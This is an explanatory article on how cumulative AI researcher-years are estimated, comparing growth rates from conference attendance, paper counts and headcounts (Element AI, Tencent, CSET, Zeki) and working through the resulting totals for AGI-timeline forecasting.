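# Published estimates of cumulative AI researcher-years compared

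## What a cumulative researcher-year total is and how one is built

A cumulative researcher-year total is an estimate of all the human work that has gone into artificial intelligence (AI) research since the field began. Historians usually date that beginning to 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College gave the field its name. One researcher working for one year contributes one researcher-year, and fifty researchers working for two years contribute a hundred. Nobody kept a register of AI researchers over those decades, so anyone estimating a total has to take the few numbers that exist and fill in the rest with an assumption about growth.

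### The question behind the total

The total matters mostly to people who forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. AGI has been one of the field's central aims since the Dartmouth workshop, but researchers had not built it when Davidson wrote. The more work researchers have done without success, the stronger the evidence that AGI is hard to build, and a researcher-year total is one way to measure that work.

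A simpler alternative is to count calendar years, but that gives a year in the late 1950s, when a few dozen people worked on AI, the same weight as a year in which tens of thousands did. Sinick, who co-wrote a study of the field's size for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety, argued that funding, computing power and quality-adjusted researcher-years bear on progress more directly than calendar years do. Davidson compared several units of effort, which an explainer by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, lists as a calendar year, a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system, and a 1% increase in total researcher-years.

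The preference for a percentage increase comes from economics. In a standard model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, the rate at which technology improves equals a constant, times the number of researchers, times the current level of technology raised to some power φ. Earlier discoveries make later ones easier if φ is positive and harder if it is negative. Davidson showed that if φ is below 1, as the historical data suggest, the level of technology depends on past labour only through the cumulative total, and equals a constant times that total raised to the power 1/(1 − φ). If φ is 0.5, that power is 2, so a 1% increase in the total raises the level of technology by about 2%, whether the increase happens in 1960 or in 2020.

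Calendar years are a reasonable stand-in for researcher-years if the number of researchers grows at a steady exponential rate. After the first few decades, each calendar year then adds roughly the same percentage to the total, and the two ways of counting differ only by a constant factor. This no longer holds when growth speeds up or slows down, or when someone compares AI with a field that grew at a different pace.

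The total treats a thousand people working for one year as equal to one person working for a thousand years, although some research has to happen in sequence. Davidson lists this among the measure's drawbacks. He also concedes that people tend to join a field that is going well, so a fast-growing total partly reflects earlier success and is not purely a tally of failed attempts.

Cumulative researcher-year totals also have uses outside AGI forecasting. niplav (2025), a pseudonymous entrant in a contest for rough quantitative estimates, wanted one for an argument about deep learning, the training of large neural networks. A person can believe that deep learning is enough to produce very capable machines without believing the stronger claim that no cleverer route exists. The main evidence for the stronger claim is that able people have spent some 70 years looking for such a route, and that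 evidence is hard to weigh without knowing how many people looked.

### Terms

The headcount L is the number of AI researchers active in a given year. The cumulative total R is the sum of all researcher-years from the start date to that year. The growth rate g is the yearly percentage increase in the headcount.

A proxy is something countable, such as papers, conference attendance or society memberships, used in place of a count of researchers. Most estimates in this literature use proxies because direct counts hardly exist. Proxies are better for estimating growth rates than levels. If every researcher always wrote two papers a year, the number of papers would be twice the number of researchers but would grow at the same rate. If papers per researcher rise by 2% a year, however, a growth rate taken from papers will be about two percentage points too high.

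The choice of who counts as a researcher directly affects L. A professor who teaches for half the year contributes perhaps half a researcher-year but counts as one in a headcount. Sinick found that author databases may list the same person under both artificial intelligence and machine learning, so adding the two lists counts some people twice, while leaving out the machine learning list drops people whom most readers would call AI researchers.

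Adjusting for quality is harder still. A plain researcher-year gives the same weight to a founder of the field and to someone who wrote one forgotten paper. In long-run data that Sinick cites, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price found that the number of scientists doubled about every 15 years, while the better work doubled only every 20 and the weaker work every 10. If AI follows a similar pattern, a quality-adjusted headcount has grown more slowly than the raw one, and a larger share of the good work lies in the past than a raw total implies. Nobody has made this adjustment for AI in a way that others could check, so the researcher-years below are unadjusted.

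### The formula

Suppose the headcount grows at a constant continuous rate g, starting from L₀. After t years it is

L(t) = L₀ × e^(gt)

The cumulative total after T years is the area under this curve between the start and the present:

R = ∫₀ᵀ L₀ × e^(gt) dt = (L₀ × e^(gT) − L₀) / g

The first term in the bracket is the headcount now and the second is the headcount at the start, so

**R = (L now − L at start) / g**

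The starting headcount is tiny next to the present one, and dropping it gives the version that does nearly all the work in practice:

**R ≈ L / g**

Davidson defines the total as an integral over all past time rather than from 1956. If the number of researchers grows exponentially at a constant rate g, the starting term is then zero and the total is exactly L/g, where L is the number of researchers at the end of the period.

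A field of 10,000 researchers that has grown at 10% a year has a total of about 100,000 researcher-years (10,000 / 0.10), equal to ten years of work at its present size. The headcount and the total both double roughly every seven years (0.693 / 0.10 = 6.9), so half of the total comes from the last seven years. If the field is 64 years old, as AI was in 2020, the first 32 years account for about 4% of the work.

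Price used the same arithmetic in 1961 when he wrote that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who ever lived were alive at the time. If the total doubles every 15 years, it grows eightfold in 45 years, which is roughly how long a scientist lives after entering the profession. Only one-eighth of all scientists would therefore have entered the profession more than 45 years earlier.

Because most of the researcher-years are recent, the choice of start date matters much less. The usual choice is the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, but Davidson also considers 1945, when the first digital computers appeared, and about 2000, when a very rich buyer could first afford computing power comparable to a brain's. In the toy field, the headcount 64 years ago was about 17. Extending the same growth back indefinitely before that date adds fewer than 200 researcher-years to the 100,000. Starting in 2000 instead of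 1956 leaves out 44 of the 64 years but only about 14% of the researcher-years.

The formula uses a continuous growth rate, but published growth rates are nearly always year-on-year percentages. The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of one plus the yearly rate. Growth of 10% a year is a continuous rate of 9.5%, which raises a total of 100,000 researcher-years to 105,000. That difference hardly matters given how poor the inputs are. At 40% a year the continuous rate is 33.6%, and dividing by 0.40 instead gives a total about 16% too low.

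The other refinement is to apply the formula to each period of growth separately and add the results. This is needed when the growth rate changes over time, as it did in AI, which went through slumps in funding and interest (the "AI winters") and then a boom. Suppose the field reached its 10,000 researchers through a long period of continuous growth at 7%, followed by five years at 30%. Five years ago there were about 2,200 researchers. The recent period contributes (10,000 − 2,200) / 0.30, or about 26,000 researcher-years, and the earlier one about 2,200 / 0.07, or 32,000, for a total of 58,000. Using 30% throughout would have given 33,000, and using 7% throughout would have given 143,000. So projecting the growth rate of a recent boom back to 1956 makes the total too small, and using a slow long-run average makes it too large.

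### From the end or from the start

An end-anchored estimate starts with a recent headcount and works backwards, assuming the field was a little smaller in each earlier year. It depends heavily on who counted as a researcher in that headcount, but its advantage is that the best-documented years are also when most of the work took place.

A start-anchored estimate begins with an assumed number of researchers in 1956 and compounds it forward to the present. It requires no modern census, but any error in the growth rate compounds over six or seven decades.

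A higher growth rate therefore lowers an end-anchored total but raises a start-anchored one. If g rises from 10% to 12% in the toy case, the end-anchored total falls from 100,000 to 83,000, because a faster-growing field of the same present size must have been smaller in the past. The start-anchored total, built forwards from the same 17 people over 64 years, rises from 100,000 to 300,000. Errors of two percentage points are common in this literature, so there is little reason to trust a start-anchored total until someone has compared the present-day headcount it implies with an actual count.

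An author who has headcounts for the first and last years can calculate the growth rate g by dividing the natural logarithm of the ratio of the last to the first by the number of years between them. The total is then not very sensitive to the guess about 1956. With 10,000 researchers at the end of 64 years, a start of 10 people implies growth of 10.8% a year and a total of about 93,000 researcher-years, while a start of 100 implies 7.2% and about 138,000. A tenfold difference in the starting headcount therefore changes the total by a factor of about 1.5, provided that growth was steady.

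### What the published sources contain

Explicit totals are rare, though niplav published one from a start-anchored simulation. Most other "reconstructions" of the field's cumulative effort are only published inputs, from which a reader has to calculate the total using the arithmetic above.

One reason for the shortage is that the best-known use of the total does not depend on its absolute size. It counts 1% increases in the total, which would stay the same if every headcount since 1956 were multiplied by five. Davidson therefore needed only a growth rate, which he had to infer because none of the sources he reviewed reported the average growth in the number of AI researchers.

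The sources he drew on measured different things. AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, compiled attendance at large conferences. Stanford University's annual AI Index tracked peer-reviewed papers, and the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, tracked AI publications more broadly. Two companies estimated headcounts. Element AI, a Canadian start-up, counted people who had published research, while Tencent, the Chinese technology group, counted a much wider range of people across the industry. MIRI's study mostly measured the size of AI relative to computer science as a whole. Epoch AI's measures of research input are also relative, because they track change over time rather than the absolute number of years worked.

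| Source | Total | Headcount | Growth rate | Relative index of input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| niplav | Yes, simulated from 1956 | Simulated for each year | Assumed, by period | No |
| Element AI | No | Yes, published researchers | Yes, for a single year | No |
| Tencent | No | Yes, broad definition | No | No |
| AI Impacts | No | No | Yes, conference attendance | No |
| AI Index | No | No | Yes, peer-reviewed papers | No |
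| OECD | No | No | Yes, AI publications | No |
| Davidson | No | Assumed for 1956 only | Yes, chosen from several proxies | No |
| Sinick | No | Partial, society memberships | Yes, publications and funding | Yes, AI as a share of computer science |
| Epoch AI | No | No | No | Yes, research input over time |

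## Growth rates inferred from conferences, papers and memberships

Published data on AI research give growth rates from 3% to about 40% a year. Most of these rates come from conference attendance or paper counts, because organisers and publishers keep those records. For the same present-day headcount, assuming 3% annual growth gives a total number of researcher-years more than three times as large as assuming 12%.

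### Conference attendance

The fastest growth rate that Davidson collected comes from conferences. AI Impacts' short page *AI conference attendance* bases its calculations on a spreadsheet that the AI Index team compiled from the conferences' own figures. Six of the seven largest AI conferences together drew 27,396 people in 2018, and their attendance had grown by an average of 21% a year since 2011. AI Impacts left the seventh, the robotics conference IROS, out of the growth calculation because it had no figure for 2018. IROS had drawn 2,678 people in 2017, too few to change the result much. Six smaller conferences drew another 4,754 people in 2018.

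The page also gives the growth as a factor of 3.76 between 2011 and 2019. That factor equals 21% a year over seven years but only 18% over eight, so 2019 looks like a mistake for 2018.

The 27,396 is a count of attendances, so it counts a researcher who went to three of the conferences three times and leaves out one who went to none. It also includes recruiters, salespeople and curious engineers. None of this affects the growth rate if the mix stays the same, but a boom is likely to change the mix. If researchers made up 80% of attendees in 2011 and 60% in 2018, for example, their attendance would have grown by about 16% a year instead of 21%. Those shares are invented, and the attendance totals don't show the real ones.

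The period is a bigger problem because it starts in 2011, a year before a neural network's success in an image-recognition contest revived interest in deep learning, and ends with the boom still under way. Extrapolating backwards from the 2018 attendance at 21% a year gives a single person in about 1964. AI already had more than one researcher in 1956, so growth over the whole history must have been much slower.

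*The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) gives an expected attendance of 13,500 for that year's NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, up 41% from 2018. Two other large conferences were growing at around 30% a year.

Estimated growth in attendance after 2018 depends on which conferences one compares. AI Index (2026) puts total attendance in 2025 at about 101,000. Compared with the 32,150 people at AI Impacts' twelve conferences in 2018, that is growth of 18% a year, but the two sets of conferences differ. The text of the 2026 edition lists 16 conferences, but the total adds up only if one includes a seventeenth, the language-processing conference ACL. The previous edition's series, as charted in Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025), covered thirteen.

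A fairer comparison uses the four conferences for which the conference chapter of the 2019 AI Index gives attendance.

| Conference | 2019 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS (machine learning) | 13,500 (expected) | 26,380 | 11.8% |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 9,227 | 9,380 | 0.3% |
| ICML (machine learning) | 6,400 | 8,000 | 3.8% |
| IJCAI (AI in general) | 3,015 | 2,370 | −3.9% |
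| All four | 32,142 | 46,130 | 6.2% |

NeurIPS accounts for 92% of the increase, and the other three together barely grew. A fixed set of conferences misses people who go to newer ones, so these figures don't show that the field nearly stopped growing. ICLR, a younger conference on deep learning, grew by at least 24% a year, from fewer than 3,000 attendees in 2019 to about 11,000 in 2025. Adding it to the four raises their combined rate from 6% to at least 8%. However, if the set keeps expanding, each addition creates apparent growth.

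Online attendance makes the recent figures even harder to interpret. ICML's attendance rose sharply in 2021, likely because the conference was virtual that year, according to Our World in Data. Someone who watches two talks from home may count the same as someone who attends in person for a week. The 2026 AI Index combines in-person, virtual and hybrid attendance, and warns that organisers find virtual attendance difficult to measure. The 2019 figures predate the switch to virtual formats, so if online participants raised the 2025 figures, in-person growth at the four conferences was below 6%.

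### Counts of papers

Sinick's 2014 study for MIRI took its paper counts from Microsoft Academic Search, a database of scholarly papers. The number of AI publications at least doubled every five years between 1965 and 1995 (about 15% a year), then grew by about 50% every five years until 2010 (about 8% a year). Over the whole 45 years, publications grew roughly 216-fold, or 12.7% a year.

Davidson preferred a figure of 11.4% a year, for peer-reviewed papers over the 20 years covered by the 2019 AI Index. This is hard to reconcile with the summary at the front of that edition, where Perrault and colleagues put the increase between 1998 and 2018 at "more than 300%". Growth of 11.4% a year for 20 years multiplies the number of papers by 8.7, while a 300% increase multiplies it by four, which is 7.2% a year.

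The lower figure may be a mistake in the summary. The publications chapter of the same AI Index edition reports that AI's share of all papers tripled over those 20 years, to 3% of journal articles and 9% of conference papers, and "more than 300%" could be a loose restatement of that. If the share tripled while the number of AI papers rose 8.7-fold, the total number of papers in the database must have grown by about 5.4% a year. An earlier edition, AI Index (2017), also supports the higher rate. It reports that the yearly number of computer science papers tagged "Artificial Intelligence" had risen more than ninefold since 1996, which is at least 11% a year even if the data ran up to 2017. A rate of 11.4% therefore looks about right for this database.

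Davidson's appendix adds two sources that are harder to assess. One is OECD data, in which AI publications grew by 9% a year from 1980 to 2019 but by only 3% a year in the last ten years of that period. If both figures are compound rates, growth before those ten years must have averaged about 11% a year. The other is an article by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the growth in the number of researchers between 3% and 12% a year. The article is unpublished, so readers can't check how he arrived at those bounds.

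The OECD's 3% is puzzling because it covers the same decade in which conference attendance more than tripled. The 2019 AI Index reports that over nearly the same years, 2010 to 2019, the number of AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, rose more than twentyfold, or over 39% a year. That rate would be a poor estimate of growth in the number of researchers, because posting papers on arXiv was becoming normal practice over the same years. For example, a researcher who wrote two papers a year throughout but only began posting them in 2015 would add to arXiv's growth even though the number of researchers had not changed.

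Other databases have the same problem to a lesser degree. Scopus, the source of the 11.4%, mostly covers peer-reviewed work. Microsoft Academic Graph covers more publications but lacks some that Scopus has. The data taken from a single database can also change. AI Index (2021) used an entirely new set of Scopus publications for its 2019 data, and its totals differ from those in earlier editions. Anyone who takes a starting value from one edition and a final value from another will count the revision as growth.

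The AI Index has since moved to OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. In the 2026 AI Index, English-language AI publications rise from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, or 8.8% a year, with growth of 6.3% in the final year. Conference papers fell from 36.6% to 23.8% of the total over that period, so their number grew by less than 5% a year. Some of the fall in share may be due to a delay, since papers often appear as preprints before the database assigns them to a conference. Still, an estimate based only on conference papers would put the field's growth at about half the rate for all publications.

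### From papers to people

Even a perfect count of papers would leave the number of researchers open. Call each author's name on a paper a byline. The total number of bylines can be worked out in two ways:

**researchers × bylines per researcher = papers × authors per paper**

The growth rate of researchers equals the growth rate of papers, plus that of authors per paper, minus that of bylines per researcher. This is exact for continuous rates and approximate for yearly ones. Paper counts therefore understate headcount growth when teams get larger and overstate it when the same people put their names on more papers.

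Changes in authors per paper and in bylines per researcher can greatly affect headcount estimates based on paper counts. Suppose a field produces 1,000 papers with three authors each, and the average researcher has 1.5 bylines, so there are 2,000 researchers. Later the field produces 2,000 papers with five authors each, which gives 10,000 bylines. If researchers still average 1.5 bylines, there are about 6,700 of them, and the headcount has more than tripled while the number of papers has doubled. If they average four, there are 2,500 researchers, an increase of only a quarter.

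Azad and Banu (2024), in *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, analysed 87,137 papers from 11 large conferences between 2014 and 2023. The number of authors grew along with the number of papers at most of the conferences, and more than 13,000 different people had a paper at NeurIPS in 2023. The number of prolific authors, defined as those with at least five papers at one conference in one year, also grew, and NeurIPS 2023 had over 250 of them. One person had more than 80 papers across the 11 conferences that year. At CVPR in 2023, about 1% of authors had their names on over half of the papers.

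This suggests that bylines per researcher have risen, at least among the most prolific, so paper counts overstate growth. But a senior researcher with 80 papers in a year almost certainly has many co-authors on each, which suggests larger teams, and these would have the opposite effect. Azad and Banu don't report the average number of authors per paper, so it is unclear from their results which effect is larger. They also count authors separately for each conference, so adding up the counts would include someone who publishes at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR three times.

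Conference rules can also distort the counts. IJCAI's paper and author counts levelled off while those of other conferences kept growing, which Azad and Banu attribute to a rule that no author may submit more than eight papers a year. The rule probably explains part of the levelling off. But IJCAI's attendance also fell by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, and a cap on submissions per author wouldn't obviously reduce attendance, so people may now prefer other conferences.

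Many AI researchers never appear in paper counts. Perrault and colleagues report that more than 60% of new AI PhDs went to industry in 2018, up from 20% in 2004. In the 2026 AI Index, companies account for over 90% of notable AI models released in 2025 but only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024. A researcher who leaves a university for a company that keeps its methods secret is still working on AI but no longer publishes. Paper counts have therefore probably understated recent growth.

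Author counts also err in the opposite direction, by including people who do little or no AI research. AI methods have spread into medicine, climate science and other fields, and a cardiologist who uses a neural network in one article may count as an AI author despite contributing perhaps a few weeks of AI research, if any. Whether these part-time authors outnumber the industry researchers who don't publish depends largely on what the total is meant to include.

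### Memberships and shares of computer science

MIRI's study compared AI with computer science because a database that overcounts AI papers probably overcounts computer science papers too, so some of the error cancels out in the ratio. Overall, the study concluded that AI research amounted to about 10% of computer science research.

Society memberships fit that figure reasonably well. The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society had about 7,000 members, 8% as many as the IEEE Computer Society, which had about 85,000. Sinick also estimated that AI received about 9% of the US National Science Foundation's computer science funding in 2011, assuming that three programmes split one budget equally. The Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, had gone to AI work about 13% of the time.

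Microsoft Academic Search gives a less tidy picture. It listed machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing separately from artificial intelligence.

| AI as a share of computer science | "Artificial intelligence" alone | With related fields |
|---|---|---|
| Journals | 8% | 13% |
| Top conferences | 10% | 16% |
| Publications, 2005–2010 | 10% | 20% |
| Authors | 16% | 39% |
| Organisations | 63% | 192% |

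The last row can't be right, since AI cannot have nearly twice as many organisations as the discipline it belongs to. Sinick called the high figure for organisations a puzzle and gave it little weight. The other rows matter more, because they show that including the related fields doubles AI's share of publications. The later OpenAlex figure is much higher still, at 40.9% of computer science publications in 2024. AI has grown faster than the rest of computer science in recent years, but some of the jump probably comes from labelling. OpenAlex uses software to assign topics from titles and abstracts, so a paper can count as AI without appearing under an "artificial intelligence" heading.

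MIRI's study cites a US government figure of 26,700 computer and information science researchers in the United States. If AI's share were 10%, that would mean about 2,700 AI researchers. The study doesn't make this calculation, which would cover only one country.

The study's largest number is 260,000 AI authors, from Microsoft Academic Search, which is 37 times the membership of the IEEE society. The figure has no year attached and seems to include everyone the database had listed under AI, whether they were still active or had written one paper in 1985. It is closer to the number of people who had ever worked on AI than to the number active at any one time. Multiplying it by the average time each person spent in the field would give researcher-years. An average of two years would give 520,000 researcher-years and five years would give 1.3 million, but the study has no data on this average.

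A newer count, by the data company Zeki, has similar limits. Its figures in the 2026 AI Index show 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, and about 523,000 across the 21 countries in the report's chart. The chart omits China, which published more AI papers than any other country. The count includes people who produced papers, data collections or models, so it is broader than a list of published researchers. It is also five times the attendance at all the conferences in the AI Index series, which is a good reason not to treat attendance as a headcount.

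MIRI's study says its authors had not looked at the number of AI researchers in enough depth to estimate how fast it was growing. As a "very weak proxy", they offered the growth in science and engineering researchers across OECD countries, which was 3.3% a year from 1995 to 2005. The budget of the National Science Foundation division that funds AI grew far faster, by 530% between 1996 and 2011, or about 13% a year. But budgets also rise with salaries and prices, and this one jumped 60% in 2003.

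In the study's data, AI's share of computer science publications was about the same in each five-year period from 1990 to 2010. If that share roughly tracks AI's share of computer scientists, the number of AI researchers grew at about the same rate as the number of computer scientists over those two decades. A good historical count of computer scientists would then give a growth rate for AI researchers before the boom.

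### The choice of period

The published rates look less contradictory when one sorts them by the period they cover.

| Measure | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications (Sinick) | 1965–2010 | 12.7% |
| AI publications, OECD (Davidson) | 1980–2019 | 9% |
| Peer-reviewed AI papers, AI Index (Davidson) | About 1998–2018 | 11.4% |
| AI publications (Sinick) | 1995–2010 | 8% |
| AI publications, OpenAlex (AI Index) | 2013–2024 | 8.8% |
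| AI publications, OECD (Davidson) | Ten years to 2019 | 3% |
| AI papers on arXiv (AI Index) | 2010–2019 | Over 39% |
| Large-conference attendance (AI Impacts) | 2011–2018 | 21% |
| Attendance at four conferences (AI Index) | 2019–2025 | 6% |

The three series that cover 20 years or more give rates between 9% and 13%, even though they come from different databases. Nearly all of the disagreement is between estimates that cover about ten years or less. Ord's upper bound of 12% is near the top of the long-run range, but his lower bound of 3% is well below that range and is about what one would expect for scientists in general.

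Around 10% or 11% a year is therefore a reasonable estimate of average growth over the field's whole history, although it describes papers, and nobody knows how far growth in researcher numbers differed. The average is less helpful for estimating total researcher-years, because at 11.4% a year about two-thirds of them fall in the most recent decade. For an estimate that ends in 2019, the OECD data show growth of 3% in that decade, while conference attendance suggests closer to 20%.

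## Headcounts projected back to 1956

Davidson's appendix also gives two growth rates based on headcounts. For each, he took a recent number of researchers, assumed there were ten in 1956, and calculated the constant yearly growth rate that connects the two. He got 13% from Element AI's count of 22,400 published researchers, which he dates to 2019, and 17% from Tencent's count of 200,000 researchers in 2017. Both rates are higher than the 11.4% he preferred, which is based on paper counts.

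He stopped at the growth rates because his forecast needed nothing more. The same inputs are enough for a total, though, so the sums below are arithmetic on his figures and don't appear in his report. For the first count,

g = ln(22,400 / 10) / 63 = 0.1224

R = (22,400 − 10) / 0.1224 ≈ **183,000 researcher-years to 2019**

and for the second,

g = ln(200,000 / 10) / 61 = 0.1624

R = (200,000 − 10) / 0.1624 ≈ **1.23 million researcher-years to 2017**

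These are continuous rates, equivalent to annual growth of 13.0% and 17.6%, so Davidson's 17% is a little low. A headcount of ten growing at exactly 17% a year would have reached only about 144,000 after 61 years.

The second headcount is nine times the first, but the total projected from it is less than seven times as large. The second projection has to grow faster to get from ten people to 200,000, so a larger share of its work falls in the last few years. The first total equals about eight years of work at its final headcount, and the second equals about six. Most of the gap between the totals therefore comes from whom the two companies counted.

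### Element AI's conference authors

When the study came out in April 2019, VentureBeat (2019) reported that 22,400 people had written at least one paper in 2018, up 19% from 2017 and 36% from 2015. Davidson quotes the same 19% as growth between 2018 and 2019, so he probably mistook the study's publication year for the year of the count. Correcting the year raises the growth rate to 13.2% and gives about 180,000 researcher-years to 2018. Extending the total to 2019 adds a year of work by roughly 24,000 people, making it 204,000.

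Element AI (2019) counted authors at 21 leading AI conferences, in fields such as robotics, computer vision and language processing. This method gives a student who was fifth author on one paper the same weight as the professor who ran the laboratory, and it leaves out someone who published in 2017 and 2019 but spent 2018 writing a book. According to TechHQ's *There's a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity*, Element AI cautioned that the method may miss independent researchers and people in private laboratories and think tanks.

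An even stricter count would include only researchers whose work had a notable impact on the field. BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada* puts their number at about 4,000, or 18% of the authors counted. Ten people in 1956 and 4,000 in 2018 would give about 41,000 researcher-years.

Element AI also published an unrelated figure of about 22,000, which is easy to confuse with the first. It came from a 2018 study in which Element AI searched LinkedIn for people with PhD-level training in AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) quoted the figure in 2019 and noted that there was no accepted definition of an "AI expert". The 2018 study also counted 5,400 publishing experts, according to BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration*. Element AI's like-for-like comparison shows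 that the field grew by 19%, whereas comparing the 5,400 with the following year's 22,400 would wrongly suggest that it had quadrupled.

Like-for-like growth of 36% over three years is 10.8% a year, which is slower than the 13.2% average that the projection requires over six decades, even though those three years fell in the middle of a boom. This is probably partly because conferences have a limited number of places, which keeps attendance from fully reflecting the field's growth. Element AI (2020) counted arXiv contributors instead in its next study for this reason. The figure of 22,400 is therefore probably too low for 2018, and by more than a conference count would have been in 2015.

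### Tencent's practitioners

Tencent's figure comes from *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* (2017), a white paper on AI talent worldwide by Tencent Research Institute and the Chinese recruitment app BOSS Zhipin. The white paper estimates that about 300,000 people were AI researchers or direct practitioners, about 200,000 of them in industry and about 100,000 at universities.

Davidson describes the 200,000 as "researchers worldwide in tech", which keeps the restriction to industry and leaves out universities, but changes practitioners to researchers. Leaving out universities is awkward for a total that starts in 1956, because some of the field's oldest laboratories were there. According to the white paper, MIT's AI laboratory dates to 1959 and Stanford's to 1962.

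Press coverage may have helped the smaller number spread. Chen, writing in the *South China Morning Post*, reported a pool of about 300,000. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* gave 200,000 to 300,000 researchers or industry practitioners, which reads like a margin of error. In the white paper, 200,000 is the industry part of the 300,000 total.

Few of the 300,000 were established researchers. The 100,000 people at universities included just over 6,000 scholars and more than 70,000 master's and doctoral students, at 367 institutions. The white paper describes the remaining 20,000 or so only as "others". Many of the students must have been taking courses rather than doing research, since about 20,000 of them graduated each year.

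For industry, Tencent Research Institute and BOSS Zhipin measured AI talent at start-ups by number of employees, which includes accountants and salespeople. They found about 78,700 employees at 1,078 American start-ups and 39,200 at 592 Chinese ones. If all of these people are in the 200,000, they make up nearly 60% of it. The white paper doesn't break down the 200,000, so it's hard to say how many of them wrote code, let alone did research.

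Its estimates for the research teams of large technology companies are much smaller. Google had 1,500 to 2,500 people, Microsoft and IBM had 1,000 to 1,500 each, and Baidu, Tencent and Facebook had 500 to 1,000 each. The six teams total 5,000 to 8,500. Adding the 6,000 university scholars gives 11,000 to 14,500 people, fewer than Element AI's 22,400, which also includes students who published. So the two companies may not have disagreed much about the number of researchers. Tencent's figure is larger mostly because it includes start-up employees and, in the 300,000 version, students.

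The white paper warns that its data are somewhat biased. It reports that the team produced it in about two months, used databases that weren't censuses, filled gaps with averages of neighbouring entries, and consulted only a few outside experts.

### How much the starting number matters

Davidson gives no source for the figure of ten researchers in 1956. A few dozen people worked on AI by the late 1950s, so 50 is a fair alternative. The table shows the calculation with both starting numbers.

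| Final headcount | Growth from 10 | Total from 10 | Growth from 50 | Total from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,400 in 2019 (Davidson's date) | 13.0% | 183,000 | 10.2% | 231,000 |
| 22,400 in 2018 (correct date) | 13.2% | 180,000 | 10.3% | 227,000 |
| 200,000 in 2017 (industry) | 17.6% | 1.23 million | 14.6% | 1.47 million |
| 300,000 in 2017 (with universities) | 18.4% | 1.78 million | 15.3% | 2.10 million |

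Raising the assumed 1956 headcount from 10 to 50 increases the total by about a quarter with Element AI's count and by a fifth with Tencent's. Very little of the increase is work by the extra 40 people. Most of it comes from the slower growth that a larger start implies, which puts more researchers in the years between 1956 and the final count.

The projection also compares different groups of people. Ten is a plausible number of leading AI researchers in 1956, but the 2017 headcount includes whole start-ups, and the equivalent group in 1956 would have included programmers, technicians and students. Some of the 17.6% growth therefore comes from the change of definition. That figure is well above the 9% to 13% found in long series of publications, while Element AI's 13.2% is close to the top of that range.

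### How much steady growth matters

Both projections also assume that the field grew at the same rate every year, which it didn't. Existing growth estimates allow a rough correction for the conference authors. Element AI's growth of 36% in three years puts the headcount at about 16,500 in 2015. Sinick's publication data show growth of 50% every five years between 1995 and 2010. If the number of researchers grew at that pace from 1995 to 2015, it was about 3,250 in 1995. Growing from ten people in 1956 to 3,250 in 1995 requires growth of 16% a year, close to the roughly 15% at which publications grew over most of that period.

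| Period | Headcount at start and end | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–1995 | 10 to 3,250 | 22,000 |
| 1995–2015 | 3,250 to 16,500 | 163,000 |
| 2015–2018 | 16,500 to 22,400 | 58,000 |
| Total | | 243,000 |

This total is about a third higher than the 180,000 researcher-years estimated from steady growth. It uses the number of papers as an imperfect proxy for the number of researchers, but the upward adjustment is probably in the right direction. If growth was fastest in the early decades, the field was already fairly large by the 1990s and so spent more years at a substantial size.

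Tencent's count most likely errs the other way, because much of the industry workforce was new. In BOSS Zhipin's recruitment data, the number of people in China looking for AI jobs had doubled every year for three years. Nearly half of them had less than three years' work experience, and few of the rest had held an AI job before. The data cover job seekers in one country, so they can't give a growth rate for the world's AI employees. As an illustration, if the 200,000 had doubled in each of the two years before 2017, there would have been 50,000 in 2015, and the total from 1956 would be about 560,000, less than half of the 1.23 million.

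Nobody knows how large the population Tencent counted was even two years before the count. A plausible guess about its size in those two years changes the total more than raising the 1956 starting number from ten people to 50.

### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The most careful recent headcount covers only the United States. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), a study for CSET, estimated that about 519,000 people worked on AI development there in March 2026. The count covers people who design, train, fine-tune, scale and deploy AI systems, a much broader group than researchers. Data scientists and data engineers are the most common occupations, managers make up a large share, and project managers count if their job contributes directly to technical development.

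Their method starts from job advertisements, about a thousand of which experts labelled by hand. The team used these labels and some 60 rules to train a classifier, which they ran on 485 million American advertisements from 2010 to early 2026. For each occupation, they then multiplied the share of advertisements that were for AI development by the number of people employed. For example, if half of the advertisements for data scientists are for AI development, they count half of all employed data scientists.

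That last step assumes that current employees do the same mix of work that job advertisements describe. Rathinam and Kinoshita acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles. In a growing field, advertisements probably overrepresent newer kinds of work, which would make the estimate too high.

The classifier may add to the error. In the test, 86% of the advertisements it marked as AI development were marked correctly. But 45 of the 108 test advertisements were for AI development, compared with fewer than 1% of those in the full data. When such advertisements are so rare, even a low rate of false positives can account for a large share of those the classifier marks, so the 86% doesn't apply to the full data.

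The definition of an AI worker still matters far more than any of this. CSET's older approach, which counted whole occupations, gives nearly 28 million AI workers in the United States from the same data, 54 times the 519,000. Projecting the 519,000 back to ten people in 1956 implies 16.8% annual growth and a total of about 3.3 million worker-years. That total covers AI development work in one country, and reading it as researcher-years would repeat the problem with Tencent's figure on a larger scale.

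Zeki's count of 523,000 authors and inventors in 2025 is still the closest to a current global count, though it leaves out China. It is closer to a count of researchers than CSET's is, and its US figure is well under half of CSET's. The same projection, starting from ten people in 1956, gives a total of about 3.3 million researcher-years. This agrees with the CSET result only by coincidence, because the two counts cover different people in different places.

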